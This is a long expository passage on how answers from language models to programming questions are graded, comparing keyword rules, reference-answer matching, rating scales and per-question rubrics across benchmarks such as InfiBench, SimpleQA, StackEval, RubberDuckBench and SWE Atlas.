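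The rule is harder to defend when it rejects a newer correct answer. Tailwind CSS 3.4, released in December 2023, added a prefix, `*:`, that targets all direct children (Tailwind CSS, 2023). Recommending `*:p-4` to add space inside each child is now correct, but that answer would also score zero because it contains neither `&` nor `>`. The experts could not have known about the prefix, because the benchmark's questions and answers date from June 2023 or earlier.

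Keyword lists can also keep rewarding outdated advice. One JavaScript question gives a third of a point for each of "less secure app", "app password" and "factor authentication", so it is probably about a program signing in to a Google account. Google's *Control access to less secure apps* explains that since May 1, 2025, Google Workspace accounts have not supported apps that sign in with only a username and password, and that such apps must use OAuth instead. An answer that told a Workspace user to allow less secure apps would still earn a third of a point, but recommending OAuth would earn nothing.

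Even an up-to-date keyword can appear in a useless answer. Another question is about the limits of `dd()`, a debugging function in the PHP framework Laravel, and gives half a point for "override" and half for "dump" or "dumper". Because `dd` is short for "dump and die", an answer could earn half a point just by explaining the name. Answers that list every plausible fix also have an advantage, because they are more likely to include the right words. An expert can write stricter rules to prevent this, but they will reject more of the correct answers that use different wording.

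Blank filling tries to avoid the problem by giving the model a sentence to complete. In a question about Dart, a language for mobile apps, the model had to name three types of button and two properties. Each of the first three blanks accepts any of the three button names, so a model that repeated one name three times would score as well as one that listed all three. GPT-4 filled in all five blanks correctly but then added more text, against the instructions. The extra text caused errors in the program that locates the filled blanks, and the score fell from 1.0 to 0.2. Li and colleagues regard blank filling as partly a test of following instructions, so some penalty is reasonable, but a score of 0.2 would mislead someone who wanted to know whether GPT-4 understood Dart's buttons.

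### InfiBench against human experts

To check their method, Li and colleagues picked 100 questions at random and collected a pair of answers to each from two of three models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Codestral). Human experts judged which answer was more correct, or whether both were correct or both incorrect. The experts did not know which models had written the answers or how the automatic graders had scored them.

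The researchers converted InfiBench's scores into the same four verdicts. If two answers' scores differed by more than 0.2 points, the higher-scoring answer won. Otherwise, both counted as correct if the higher score was above 0.5, and as incorrect if not. They also had GPT-4o judge each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed the second time, and recorded a preference only if it was the same both times.

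| Experts' verdict | Pairs | InfiBench gave the same verdict | GPT-4o gave the same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer better | 31 | 23 | 23 |
| Second answer better | 23 | 17 | 12 |
| Both correct | 34 | 10 | 15 |
| Both incorrect | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 56 | 50 |

Li and colleagues' main result is that InfiBench agreed with experts on 85.1% of pairs (40 of 47) and GPT-4o on 77.8% (35 of 45), counting only pairs where both the experts and the automatic grader clearly preferred one answer. Across all 100 pairs and all four verdicts, agreement was only 56% for InfiBench and 50% for GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the full results, is 0.41 for InfiBench and 0.29 for GPT-4o.

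The samples are too small to establish that InfiBench was the better grader. Li and colleagues claim only "more than 80%" confidence, short of the 95% that researchers usually look for. If three of InfiBench's 40 matching verdicts had not matched, its match rate would have been 78.7%, almost the same as GPT-4o's.

The choice of experts may also have favoured InfiBench, because they had written its criteria. An expert who had required `&…>…` in the Tailwind answer would probably look for it when judging answers by eye, and might overlook a valid solution that the criteria had missed. Experts who had never seen the criteria would have provided a more independent test. But the InfiBench experts often disagreed with the scores their own rules produced, so they were evidently not just applying the rules from memory.

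GPT-4o also had less information than InfiBench's program, which used rules based on an expert's knowledge of each question. Li and colleagues used a prompt from *LLM-Blender* (2023), a paper on combining the outputs of several language models. The prompt contains the instruction, any further input and the two candidate answers, but no reference answer or list of criteria. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether keyword rules are better than a language model with the same information.

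Li and colleagues attribute InfiBench's advantage to answers that looked helpful but were long-winded and contained invented details. They found that such answers misled GPT-4o more easily, whereas InfiBench required the key concepts to be present. The table partly supports this, since InfiBench recognised half of the 12 pairs in which both answers were incorrect and GPT-4o recognised none. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose the "both bad" option if the answers were bad and did not follow the instruction, and a wrong answer can still follow the instruction.

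InfiBench agreed with the experts much less often when both answers were correct. Of the 34 pairs the experts put in this group, it graded only 10 (29.4%) the same way, and in 21 others it scored one answer as better. Li and colleagues suggest that pattern matching can be too strict. With three equally weighted keywords, for example, one missing word lowers an answer's score by 0.33, which is enough to rank it below an equally good answer.

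### Why accepted human answers scored badly

Li and colleagues also ran the original Stack Overflow answers through their checks. The accepted answers scored only 52.90%, and the answers with the most votes scored 56.28%. When the program took the best score from up to ten of the highest-voted answers to each question, the total rose to 65.18%. Results varied greatly between the types of check:

| Human answers graded | All questions | Keywords | Blank filling | Unit tests |
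|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted answer | 52.90% | 67.58% | 21.73% | 6.00% |
| Highest-voted answer | 56.28% | 73.01% | 16.92% | 6.00% |
| Best of up to ten answers | 65.18% | 83.27% | 30.38% | 7.00% |

Li and colleagues attribute the low scores to their experts' paraphrasing of the questions. They present this as good news, because a model that had memorised Stack Overflow could not score highly by copying from it. But the experts were supposed to rewrite each question without changing its meaning. If they succeeded, a correct answer to the original question should also be correct for the new one.

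Paraphrasing better explains the low scores where it added new requirements. For unit tests, the experts could specify a function's name, inputs and output format. For blank filling, they supplied a template. The people who answered on Stack Overflow had seen none of this, so their low scores on these two checks are weak evidence of whether their answers were correct.

The accepted answers lost about a third of the points on keyword questions, even though these questions don't require a special format, so the criteria may have missed many valid answers. The expert may have listed terms from one good solution when the accepted answer used another, or required three related terms when one was enough. The score rose from 67.58% to 83.27% when the best of up to ten answers was counted, which fits this explanation because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that uses the expert's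 words. But some accepted answers may have been incomplete or out of date, and taking the best of ten would raise the score in that case too.

GPT-4's overall lead over the human answers depended on questions with format requirements that only the models had seen. GPT-4 scored 70.64% when the program took the best of ten attempts at each question, compared with 65.18% for up to ten human answers. With a single attempt it averaged about 57%, almost the same as the highest-voted human answer. On keyword questions alone, with up to ten answers each, the human answers scored 83.27% and GPT-4 scored 66.61%.

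Li and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are subjective because the experts had no universal standard to follow and developers disagree about what makes an answer correct. To find out how many valid answers the keyword rules reject, other experts would have to read the accepted answers that lost points and decide which deserved to lose them.

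## Grading by comparison with a reference answer

A language model can often recognise the same answer in different words, which keyword rules and word-overlap scores do poorly. If the reference is "the `port` entry is missing from `config`", a capable model can tell that "`config` has no key named `port`" means the same thing, even if nobody predicted that wording. On this view, one good reference answer per question is enough, because the grader will accept any paraphrase of it.

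A grader can rate a response on a scale, using the reference as a guide to what a good answer contains, rather than only decide whether the two match. This matters when a correct response uses a different method from the reference. If the reference removes duplicates with `dict.fromkeys` and a model writes a loop instead, a strict matcher may fail the loop, while a rater can give it full marks. But the rater then has to check that the loop works, which the reference doesn't show.

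Chandak and colleagues frame matching as whether the response R is equivalent to the reference a in the context of the question Q, written R ≡ a given Q. This replaces the harder question of whether R belongs to the answer set A_Q. They instruct the grader not to assess correctness. A response matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference, so it can be more specific ("Labrador" for "dog"). Numbers can differ by up to 1%.

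Checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than comparing it with a reference answer. For example, if a task asks for any network that contains a loop, a short program can check for the loop, but a comparison with one stored network would reject nearly every other correct answer.

### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

Many matching graders use three labels from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the labels with a question about which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

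| Label | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the whole reference answer and doesn't contradict it | Weghorst |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference, even with a hedge | Weghorst, and perhaps van Dijk |
| Not attempted | Lacks the full reference answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know" |

The grader was a version of ChatGPT that was given the question, the reference answer and the response. Wei and colleagues read 100 responses with each of the three labels and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300.

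They then derive two percentages. "Overall correct" is the share of all questions answered correctly, and "correct given attempted" leaves out the questions that the model didn't attempt. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. If a model gets c questions right and w wrong and doesn't attempt d, this simplifies to

F = 2c / (2c + 2w + d)

Suppose a model faces 100 questions and declines the 20 it is least sure of. A second version guesses on those 20 and gets five right:

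| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct given attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines when unsure | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.444 |
| Always guesses | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45% | 0.450 |

Guessing raised the F-score although three guesses in four were wrong, because an extra guess helps on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing, and suggest an alternative in which a correct answer earns 1 point, a missing answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed amount. With a penalty of 1 point, the cautious version averages 0 and the guessing version −0.10. The size of the penalty is somewhat arbitrary, but using one can change how real models rank. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (38.4 against 35.0), but it would rank lower with a 1-point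 penalty because it gave far more wrong answers (60.8% against 36.1%).

*From Conversation to Evaluation* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applied the scheme to software development. Its benchmark, SimpleDevQA, has 5,529 questions in English, Chinese and Russian, each with one short answer. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels and agreed with human graders 91% of the time (kappa 0.83). On the harder half of the questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku had almost the same accuracy when they attempted an answer (62.4% and 62.3%). GPT-4o got more questions right overall, 61.9% against 53.6%, because Haiku didn't attempt 14% of them.

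Researchers differ in how they label incomplete answers. If a function can raise three kinds of error and a model names only two, SimpleDevQA's rules count the response as not attempted. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing context in a model's weights, count incomplete answers as incorrect. A model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 incomplete ones would have a "correct given attempted" score of 67% under SimpleDevQA's rules and 60% under those in *Cortex*.

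### Ratings with the reference in view

StackEval uses a scale with four points. Shah, Genc and Araci (2024), in *StackEval*, collected 925 Stack Overflow questions in 25 programming languages, and used the accepted answer to each as its reference. The grader is a language model that looks for accuracy, completeness and relevance and then gives one score:

| Score | Category | What it means for the person asking |
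|---|---|---|
| 3 | Optimal | Accurate, detailed and useful guidance |
| 2 | Acceptable | Accurate enough to proceed without more help |
| 1 | Partially unacceptable | Some correct information, but more research needed |
| 0 | Fully unacceptable | Wrong or irrelevant, so the search continues |

A score of 2 or 3 counts as acceptable, and a model's result is the share of its answers that are acceptable. Models with the same average score can therefore get different results. A model that scores 2 on four questions and a model that scores 3, 3, 1 and 1 both average 2, but 100% of the first model's answers are acceptable, compared with 50% of the second's.

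The scale measures whether the developer can stop searching, so a working solution can earn a 3 even if it looks nothing like the reference. Even so, all six models that Shah and colleagues tested as graders were more accurate with the reference than without it.

*SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer scale and more criteria. It has 260 questions about 26 less popular Python projects, and a model has to explore their code to find the answers. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, drafted each reference answer. Human annotators then explored the code, answered independently and compared the two answers, and an expert settled any remaining disagreements. GPT-5 scored each model's response three times, from 1 to 10 on correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. The researchers averaged the three scores for each criterion and added the averages for a total out of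 50.

A response can earn many points this way without being correct. GPT-4.1, answering without access to the code, averaged only 3.42 for correctness but 9.02 for relevance and 9.23 for clarity. Its total score was 28.74, more than half the maximum.

The equal weights can even hide an improvement. These are the scores for Llama 3.3 70B, first answering directly and then with tools to explore the code:

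| | Correctness | Completeness | Relevance | Clarity | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.34 | 1.75 | 8.68 | 8.47 | 3.08 | 24.32 |
| With tools | 2.84 | 2.11 | 8.09 | 7.18 | 3.51 | 23.73 |

The tools made the answers more correct, more complete and better reasoned, but the total score fell. When Lyu and colleagues used the same five criteria to train a model, they gave correctness a weight of 0.3 and clarity 0.1 to discourage fluent but wrong answers. With those weights, the version with tools would score higher, at 4.31 out of 10 compared with 4.25.

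The completeness score depends heavily on the reference, since a response earns a 10 only if it covers all the reference's key points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest total score, and its lead was largest on completeness. That may be because it explored the code more than any other model did. But Claude Code also drafted the references, and this could have influenced which points counted as key.

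### Why multiple choice tests a different skill

Multiple choice also relies on a stored answer, but that answer is among the options, so the model being tested only has to recognise it. As described earlier, a small model could often do this from clues in the options, without being given the question.

Some of the clues are easy to spot. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. Nine options are in joules per kelvin, and the correct one is "0", with no unit. In a biology question about what bacterial cells lack, the correct option is much longer than the rest.

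Adding more wrong options doesn't necessarily stop a model from answering without seeing the question. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand an older test, MMLU, from four options to ten, which cut the expected score from guessing from 25% to 10%. Without the questions, Chandak and colleagues' small model scored 39% on the old version and 41% on the new one. Removing the clues by hand is hard too. Other researchers had made GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the HellaSwag test, partly to remove such clues, but the small model scored 93% on it without the questions, compared with 87% on the original.

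These figures show that a model can score highly without the knowledge the test is supposed to measure, though they don't prove that a model uses such clues when it can also read the question.

### How closely matching agrees with other graders

Chandak and colleagues compared the methods on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They took one model's responses to the hardest problems and measured how well each method agreed with the program, using Scott's pi:

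| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

The small matcher did much better than a judge with nearly 400 times as many parameters. This is probably because a judge without a reference has to solve the problem, or at least find a flaw in the proposed solution, while a matcher only has to compare two expressions.

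For the multiple-choice rows, pi measures whether the model succeeded on the same questions in both formats. In 85% of the mismatches for ordinary multiple choice, the model picked the right option but failed to produce the right answer on its own. Judging the options separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but a pi of only 0.43. The two accuracies were close because the disagreements on individual questions nearly cancelled out.

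Comparing mathematical expressions is fairly easy, so the study's more important test used questions with answers in ordinary language. Four models answered questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond without seeing the multiple-choice options, and two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from each set against the reference answers. The graders used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question.

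Recent models judged whether an answer matched the reference about as well as people did. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters agreed with the two human graders nearly as much as they agreed with each other, and larger models from DeepSeek and Meta reached that level. Models that judged without the reference did worse, and more than 80% of the errors made by the strongest of them were wrong answers marked correct. Matching added little to the cost of testing, and because models wrote longer responses when given options, a free-form test with a matcher cost no more than a multiple-choice test. Switching to free-form answers also changed some models' rankings.

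Because the human graders also worked from the reference, their verdicts show whether a response matched it, not whether the response was true. If a reference was wrong, a judge that correctly rejected it would have counted as mistaken. The result is therefore strong evidence that language models can compare a response with a reference, but weaker evidence that this identifies correct answers, which depends on the references. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, for example with a vague response or a list of several possible answers.

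### Questions with more than one right answer

The high agreement applies only to specific questions with a unique correct answer. Chandak and colleagues state this limit and report that removing other questions cut the data by more than half. For MMLU-Pro, an automatic screen kept 5,500 of 12,000 questions before anyone graded a response, and human annotators then kept 62% of the 800 they reviewed. If that rate held for the rest, only about 28% of the original questions would be suitable.

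Developers' questions may be even less suitable. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,000 real conversations in which people had asked ChatGPT about software development. They looked for questions with a single answer that would not change over time and that evidence could support. Only 17.1% qualified. Some of the others failed because ChatGPT's answer was wrong, so 17.1% is not an estimate of how many questions have a single answer. But they found that even when ChatGPT's answer was correct, the question often had several valid answers.

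Matching can give the wrong grade on such questions even if the grader follows its instructions perfectly. If the reference answer to the `std::map` question is "yes, `at` raises an error if the key is missing", the reply "no, they return the same value if the key is present" fails under Chandak and colleagues' rules because it doesn't contain that information, though both answers are true.

SimpleDevQA avoids the problem by asking factual questions. GPT-4o wrote three question-and-answer pairs for each of 3,000 conversations, based on the conversation and related web pages. Automatic and human checks left 5,529 of the 9,000 pairs, with answers averaging eight tokens (short pieces of text, often whole words). One user asked how to write code that follows SOLID, a set of five design principles. The benchmark instead asks for facts such as what one of the principles is. A grader can mark answers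 to such questions reliably, but a model that knows the principles may still give poor advice on applying them.

### When the reference is wrong

Careful checking doesn't remove every faulty reference. SimpleQA kept a question only if two people had independently arrived at the same answer. Wei and colleagues then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Their inspection found that 15 were correct answers the grader had wrongly failed, 13 were the third person's mistakes, and 28 were due to problems with the question or its reference. They therefore estimate that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty. One faulty question was written as if John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce had appeared at a Canadian exhibition in only one year, when it had appeared in two.

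A grader may not follow the reference it is given, even though matching answers to a faulty reference should lead it to fail correct answers and pass wrong ones. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with false ones, then gave the grader one response that matched the false reference and one that matched the original. A grader following its instructions would pass the first and fail the second.

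On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were 98.5% accurate with the original references and 49.8% accurate when each reference was replaced with an answer to some other question. A grader that failed every response would score 50%. Most of the errors were false fails, in which GPT-4o failed a response that agreed with the reference but not with what the model had learned in training. When the replacement was false but plausible, accuracy was 77.1%. Firmer instructions helped only partly, and asking GPT-4o to reason step by step led to more errors on SciQ with the random replacements.

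Lee and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of language model graders, and found that larger models were not reliably better. But GPT-5's accuracy on the harsher SciQ test fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem may be much smaller with current models.

A grader can also be right to override the reference. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a study of how models handle ambiguous questions, checked 30 of a grader's verdicts by hand and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference was about the actress in the 2003 film. The model replied that the boy and girl have no names, which is a more natural reading of the question, and the grader passed it despite the reference. The researchers counted the verdict as a mistake but conceded that the response was hard to fault.

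A grader may override a good reference because its own knowledge is wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) examined an extreme case, in which the grader answers the question first and uses its own answer as the reference. This improved its verdicts on questions it had answered correctly and worsened them on the others, where it could penalise correct responses. In software, a grader might reject a reference that describes a recent change to a library. Lee and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring, because graders followed the reference more closely on questions about fast-changing topics.

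### Accepted answers and memorised ones

Paying experts to write references is expensive, so some benchmarks use answers already accepted on Stack Overflow. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) built StackRepoQA this way, with 1,318 questions matched to 134 open-source Java projects. They treated acceptance as a practical proxy for correctness and did not check whether the accepted answers were technically correct. Acceptance shows that the person who asked was satisfied, but the answer may not be the best one or may no longer work, and other answers may also be correct.

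GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 482 of the questions. Both models also rated every response from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness, faithfulness and conciseness, with the accepted answer in view. Without access to the projects' code, GPT-4o's responses averaged 6.94 and Claude's 6.67. The graders used the scale differently. On questions that really concerned the matched project, Claude's responses averaged 5.88 when Claude graded them and 7.21 when GPT-4o did.

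Alebachew and colleagues conclude that many high scores came from reproducing Stack Overflow answers almost word for word. As evidence, they name five responses that closely followed the accepted answer, including one that repeated its advice to replace the Java type `int` with `Integer`. They also compared scores on questions from before and after each model's training data ended. Claude's average fell from 6.59 to 5.44 on the newer questions, and GPT-4o's fell from 6.97 to 5.97.

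The drop makes some memorisation likely, but it doesn't show how much. Newer questions may be about newer versions of software, which a model would know less about even if it had never memorised an answer. Five examples are too few to justify the word "many", and some of them are weak. A programmer who understood the `int` problem could easily suggest `Integer` without seeing the accepted answer.

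A grader may still be right to accept a memorised answer, but the score no longer shows that the model can understand an unfamiliar project. Using a single reference adds to the problem, as narrow tests do for code. A model that remembers the accepted answer will tend to choose the same method and mention the same points, while one that works out another solution may lose marks for being different.

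### Newer questions and several references

One remedy for memorisation is to keep adding new questions. Shah and colleagues made StackUnseen, a companion to StackEval that began with Stack Overflow questions from September 2023 to March 2024. They planned to add more every six months, since each batch is useful only until models train on it. But the newest questions have had less time to attract votes and corrections, so their accepted answers may be less reliable.

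Lyu and colleagues instead removed questions that models could answer from memory. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer without access to the code, and dropped the questions on which all three tended to do well. This filter doesn't depend on dates, but it also removes questions that are simply easy.

Neither approach helps with questions that have several right answers. For those, Chandak and colleagues recommend storing a list of references and accepting a match with any of them. In the PHP example, a matcher with references for both `pathinfo()` and `explode()` would pass all seven models that recommended one or the other. Many Stack Overflow questions have more than one well-regarded answer, so such lists are easy to collect there.

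Adding a reference answer can only increase the number of responses that pass, the opposite of adding a test. This prevents false fails, but it creates false passes if the new reference is wrong.

A list of reference answers works best when the answers differ in a few known ways. It can't include methods introduced later, such as the `*:` prefix that Tailwind added after InfiBench's experts had written their rules. No list of complete answers would be long enough for a question like how to write code that follows SOLID, although the good answers might still share several requirements.

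## Grading by a list of requirements for each question

Two developers can answer the same question with different methods and wording and still cover the same essential points. A rubric lists those points for each question, so both answers can earn the same credit. A general rating scale instead applies the same few criteria to every question. People who favour rubrics hold that correctness has several parts, and that an expert who has studied the question should decide what they are.

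### Scoring two answers line by line

Mohammed and colleagues wrote a rubric for the question of whether it matters that the code uses `at` instead of `[]`. Every answer starts with seven points and loses some for each omission or error.

| Requirement | Points | Deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Says or implies that the operations differ | 2 | 1 for not saying either way; 2 for saying they don't differ |
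| Discusses missing keys | 3 | 1 for not saying that the operations treat them differently; 1 for not saying that this code never looks one up; 2 for treating a missing key as a real possibility here |
| Discusses `const` methods | 2 | 1 for not mentioning that this method is `const`; 1 for not explaining that such a method can't call `[]` |

A `const` method in C++ is not allowed to change the object it belongs to, and `[]` can add an entry to the map. The deductions for missing keys add up to 4 points, more than the 3 available, so the 2-point deduction presumably replaces the 1-point deduction for not saying that this code never looks up a missing key.

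Here are two invented answers. Answer A reads: "Yes, they differ. If a key isn't in the map, `at` raises an error and `[]` adds a new entry." Answer B reads: "Yes, they differ. This method is `const`, so it can't call `[]`. `at` is also safer here because the key may be missing, in which case `at` raises an error but `[]` adds an entry."

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Operations differ | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
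| Missing keys | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| `const` methods | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 4 of 7 (57%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

Everything in answer A is true, but the answer doesn't say that this code never looks up a missing key, and it doesn't mention `const`. Answer B covers more but loses 2 points for wrongly saying that the key may be missing. It would have lost only 1 point if it had described the two operations without that claim.

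Mohammed and colleagues deliberately penalise false statements more than omissions, so an answer that leaves something out has to keep some points that a false one loses. An answer that said nothing relevant would lose only five of the rubric's seven points and score 29%. Scores from such a rubric are therefore higher than they would be on a scale where saying nothing earns zero.

### RubberDuckBench's results

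The benchmark's 15 rubrics took an average of 12 person-hours each to develop. The researchers studied the project and the original discussion, and wrote small programs that demonstrated the correct answer. They drafted rubrics individually, agreed on a version, and revised it after trying it on a sample of model answers.

Twenty models, most from 2025, answered every question three times. Grok 4 averaged 69.3%, Claude Opus 4 68.5% and GPT-5 67.8%. Because there were so few questions, none of the three was significantly better than the next nine models. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 each earned full marks in all three trials on just two questions, and no other model did so on more than one. On average, the models made false statements about the code or its libraries on 58.3% of the questions.

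Three of the paper's five authors used the rubrics to grade every answer by hand. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.991, where 1 means the graders agreed perfectly. Mohammed and colleagues also tried a language model as the grader but found it less reliable, with a correlation of 0.709 and errors of more than 20% in some cases. Three of the five authors helped to create the rubrics, so at least one of the graders had worked on them. Graders who had not might agree less closely.

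### Conditions for a satisfied user

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *CodeAssistBench (CAB)*, built their lists from what the person who asked the question had said. They collected 3,286 resolved GitHub issues and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet extract from each discussion the conditions an answer had to meet. In one issue, a user wanted to watch a camera's video stream although the player didn't support the stream's audio format. A satisfactory answer had to explain what the player does with unsupported audio and confirm that the video would still play.

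The conditions describe what the user needs and leave the method open, to avoid the problem of narrow tests. In the instructions to Claude, "Use numpy.where(...)" is an example of a condition that is too specific, and "A working solution" is one that is too generic. "Vectorized conditional selection" is about right, because several pieces of code could satisfy it.

The conditions are unweighted, and a correct answer must be technically sound and meet all of them. A second model plays the user in a conversation of up to ten turns, and a third grades the result as correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 194 issues from recent projects, the best of six models got 16.5% correct and another 30.4% partially correct.

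Two software engineers graded 310 answers using the same instructions as the automatic grader. They gave the same verdict on 74.8% of the answers. The automatic grader agreed with one engineer 66.5% of the time and with the other 56.1%. Kim and colleagues combined these verdicts with separate ratings of technical correctness and verbosity. They report that the grader's average agreement with the engineers was then 65.9%, which is 84.2% of the rate at which the engineers agreed with each other.

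### Rubrics applied by models at scale

The AI company Scale AI uses rubrics to grade answers to 124 questions about large open-source projects. To answer them, a coding agent must explore the project, run the software and explain what happens (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026, *SWE Atlas*). In one question, reproduced on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* page, a developer sees connection times of exactly zero and suspects a measurement bug. A correct answer must explain, among other things, that later requests reuse an open connection and so need no time to connect.

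Experts wrote an average of 10.5 requirements per question. Three other experts then checked each list, and Raghavendra and colleagues removed any requirement that at least two of them called invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Claude Opus 4.5 decides whether an answer meets each remaining requirement. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human graders on a sample of 200 (kappa 0.88), but the sample also included tasks on writing tests and reorganising code, so it is weaker evidence for the codebase questions alone. When the model graded 510 requirements five times each, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them.

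HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, is much larger, with 5,000 scenarios and about 48,000 scoring criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* (2025). GPT-4.1 applies the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as doctors' agreement with each other.

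A third example covers law and finance. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 professionals write 1,100 tasks with 19,356 requirements. All three benchmarks report macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies met and unmet requirements (1 is perfect):

| Benchmark | Grader | Macro F1 against experts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.94 |
| PRBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.80 |
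| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.71 |

GPT-4.1 graded two of these, so the choice of grader can't explain the gap between them. The kind of requirement may matter more. Whether an answer mentions a reused connection is almost a factual question, while many of HealthBench's requirements involve judging what a doctor should do.

### Weights and partial credit

The first objection to rubrics is that somebody has to choose the weights. Answer B beat answer A on the `std::map` question, but without the requirement about `const` methods, A would score 4 out of 5 and B 3 out of 5. A developer who only wants to know how the two operations behave at run time might well prefer the rubric without that requirement, and the facts about C++ don't determine which weights are right.

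Akyürek and colleagues try to make the choice of weights more consistent. Their experts first place each requirement in one of six categories, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then pick a weight within that category's range. Weights run from −10 to 10, and requirements with negative weights describe faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Independent experts agreed that 93.9% of the requirements were valid, though the weight given to a valid requirement can still be debatable.

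Low weights have one practical advantage if the less important requirements are also harder to grade consistently, because inconsistent verdicts then affect the total score less. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two language models' verdicts on 931 requirements for research reports and found that the models agreed on 74.2% of verdicts about "nice-to-have" points and 80.8% of those about core ones.

Partial credit can also hide failure. RubberDuckBench's average score of 60% suggests that models' answers were usually partly correct, but they were hardly ever complete and accurate. SWE Atlas therefore passes an answer to a codebase question only if it meets every requirement. The best system in the paper passed 40.8% of the time, and the top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard has since reached 63.2%.

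The stricter rule loses information, as an example from Raghavendra and colleagues shows. Three models had to explain why an email service sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 found the cause and reproduced the fault with test messages, but never tried a reply that matched no contact. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the cause in the code but tested only one message, and met 67% of the requirements. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and met 33%. All three failed under the stricter rule, although a developer would have found GPT-5.4's answer far more useful than Gemini's.

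An all-or-nothing rule also magnifies grading errors. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 3% of the requirements that an answer meets, and its errors are independent. A perfect answer to a question with ten requirements would then fail 26% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰). With partial credit, the same errors would lower its average score by 3%.

One compromise is to separate essential requirements from optional ones. In SWE Atlas's test-writing and refactoring tasks, only the essential requirements affect whether an answer passes, and the researchers report the rest separately. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives mandatory requirements a weight of 4 or 5 and optional ones at most 3. But if a grader adds up the points, meeting two optional requirements worth 3 each can outweigh missing a mandatory one worth 5.

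### Missing requirements and long answers

A rubric covers only what its author thought of, so a grader who follows it gives no credit for other valid points and deducts nothing for other errors. For example, `at` has been part of `std::map` since C++11, but an answer that said it was added in C++20 would lose no points under RubberDuckBench's rubric.

Kim and colleagues had programmers review their extracted conditions for 70 issues. The programmers judged 86.3% of the conditions accurate, but in 34.3% of the reviews they thought at least one condition was missing. Accuracy and completeness differed most for C++, where they judged 97.9% of the conditions accurate but thought something was missing in 73.3% of the reviews.

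Doctors' answers can score badly on rubrics that doctors wrote. On HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, compared with 59.0 for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (2026). The model may have given better answers, but the doctors may also have left out points they considered too obvious to write down, and the scores are consistent with either explanation.

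Longer answers have more chances to meet a requirement. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this by prompting two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same medical questions. The detailed answers had more than three times the median length of the concise ones, and both models scored higher with them. Some of the gain could be a real improvement, because the instruction may have changed the content of the answers as well as their length.

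HealthBench Professional discourages padding by deducting about 2.9 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. This kind of adjustment can change the ranking. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applied one to the hard version of HealthBench, where the medical model KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per answer and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1,700. KMed-31B had been ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but after the adjustment it scored 25.3, below GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 32.0.

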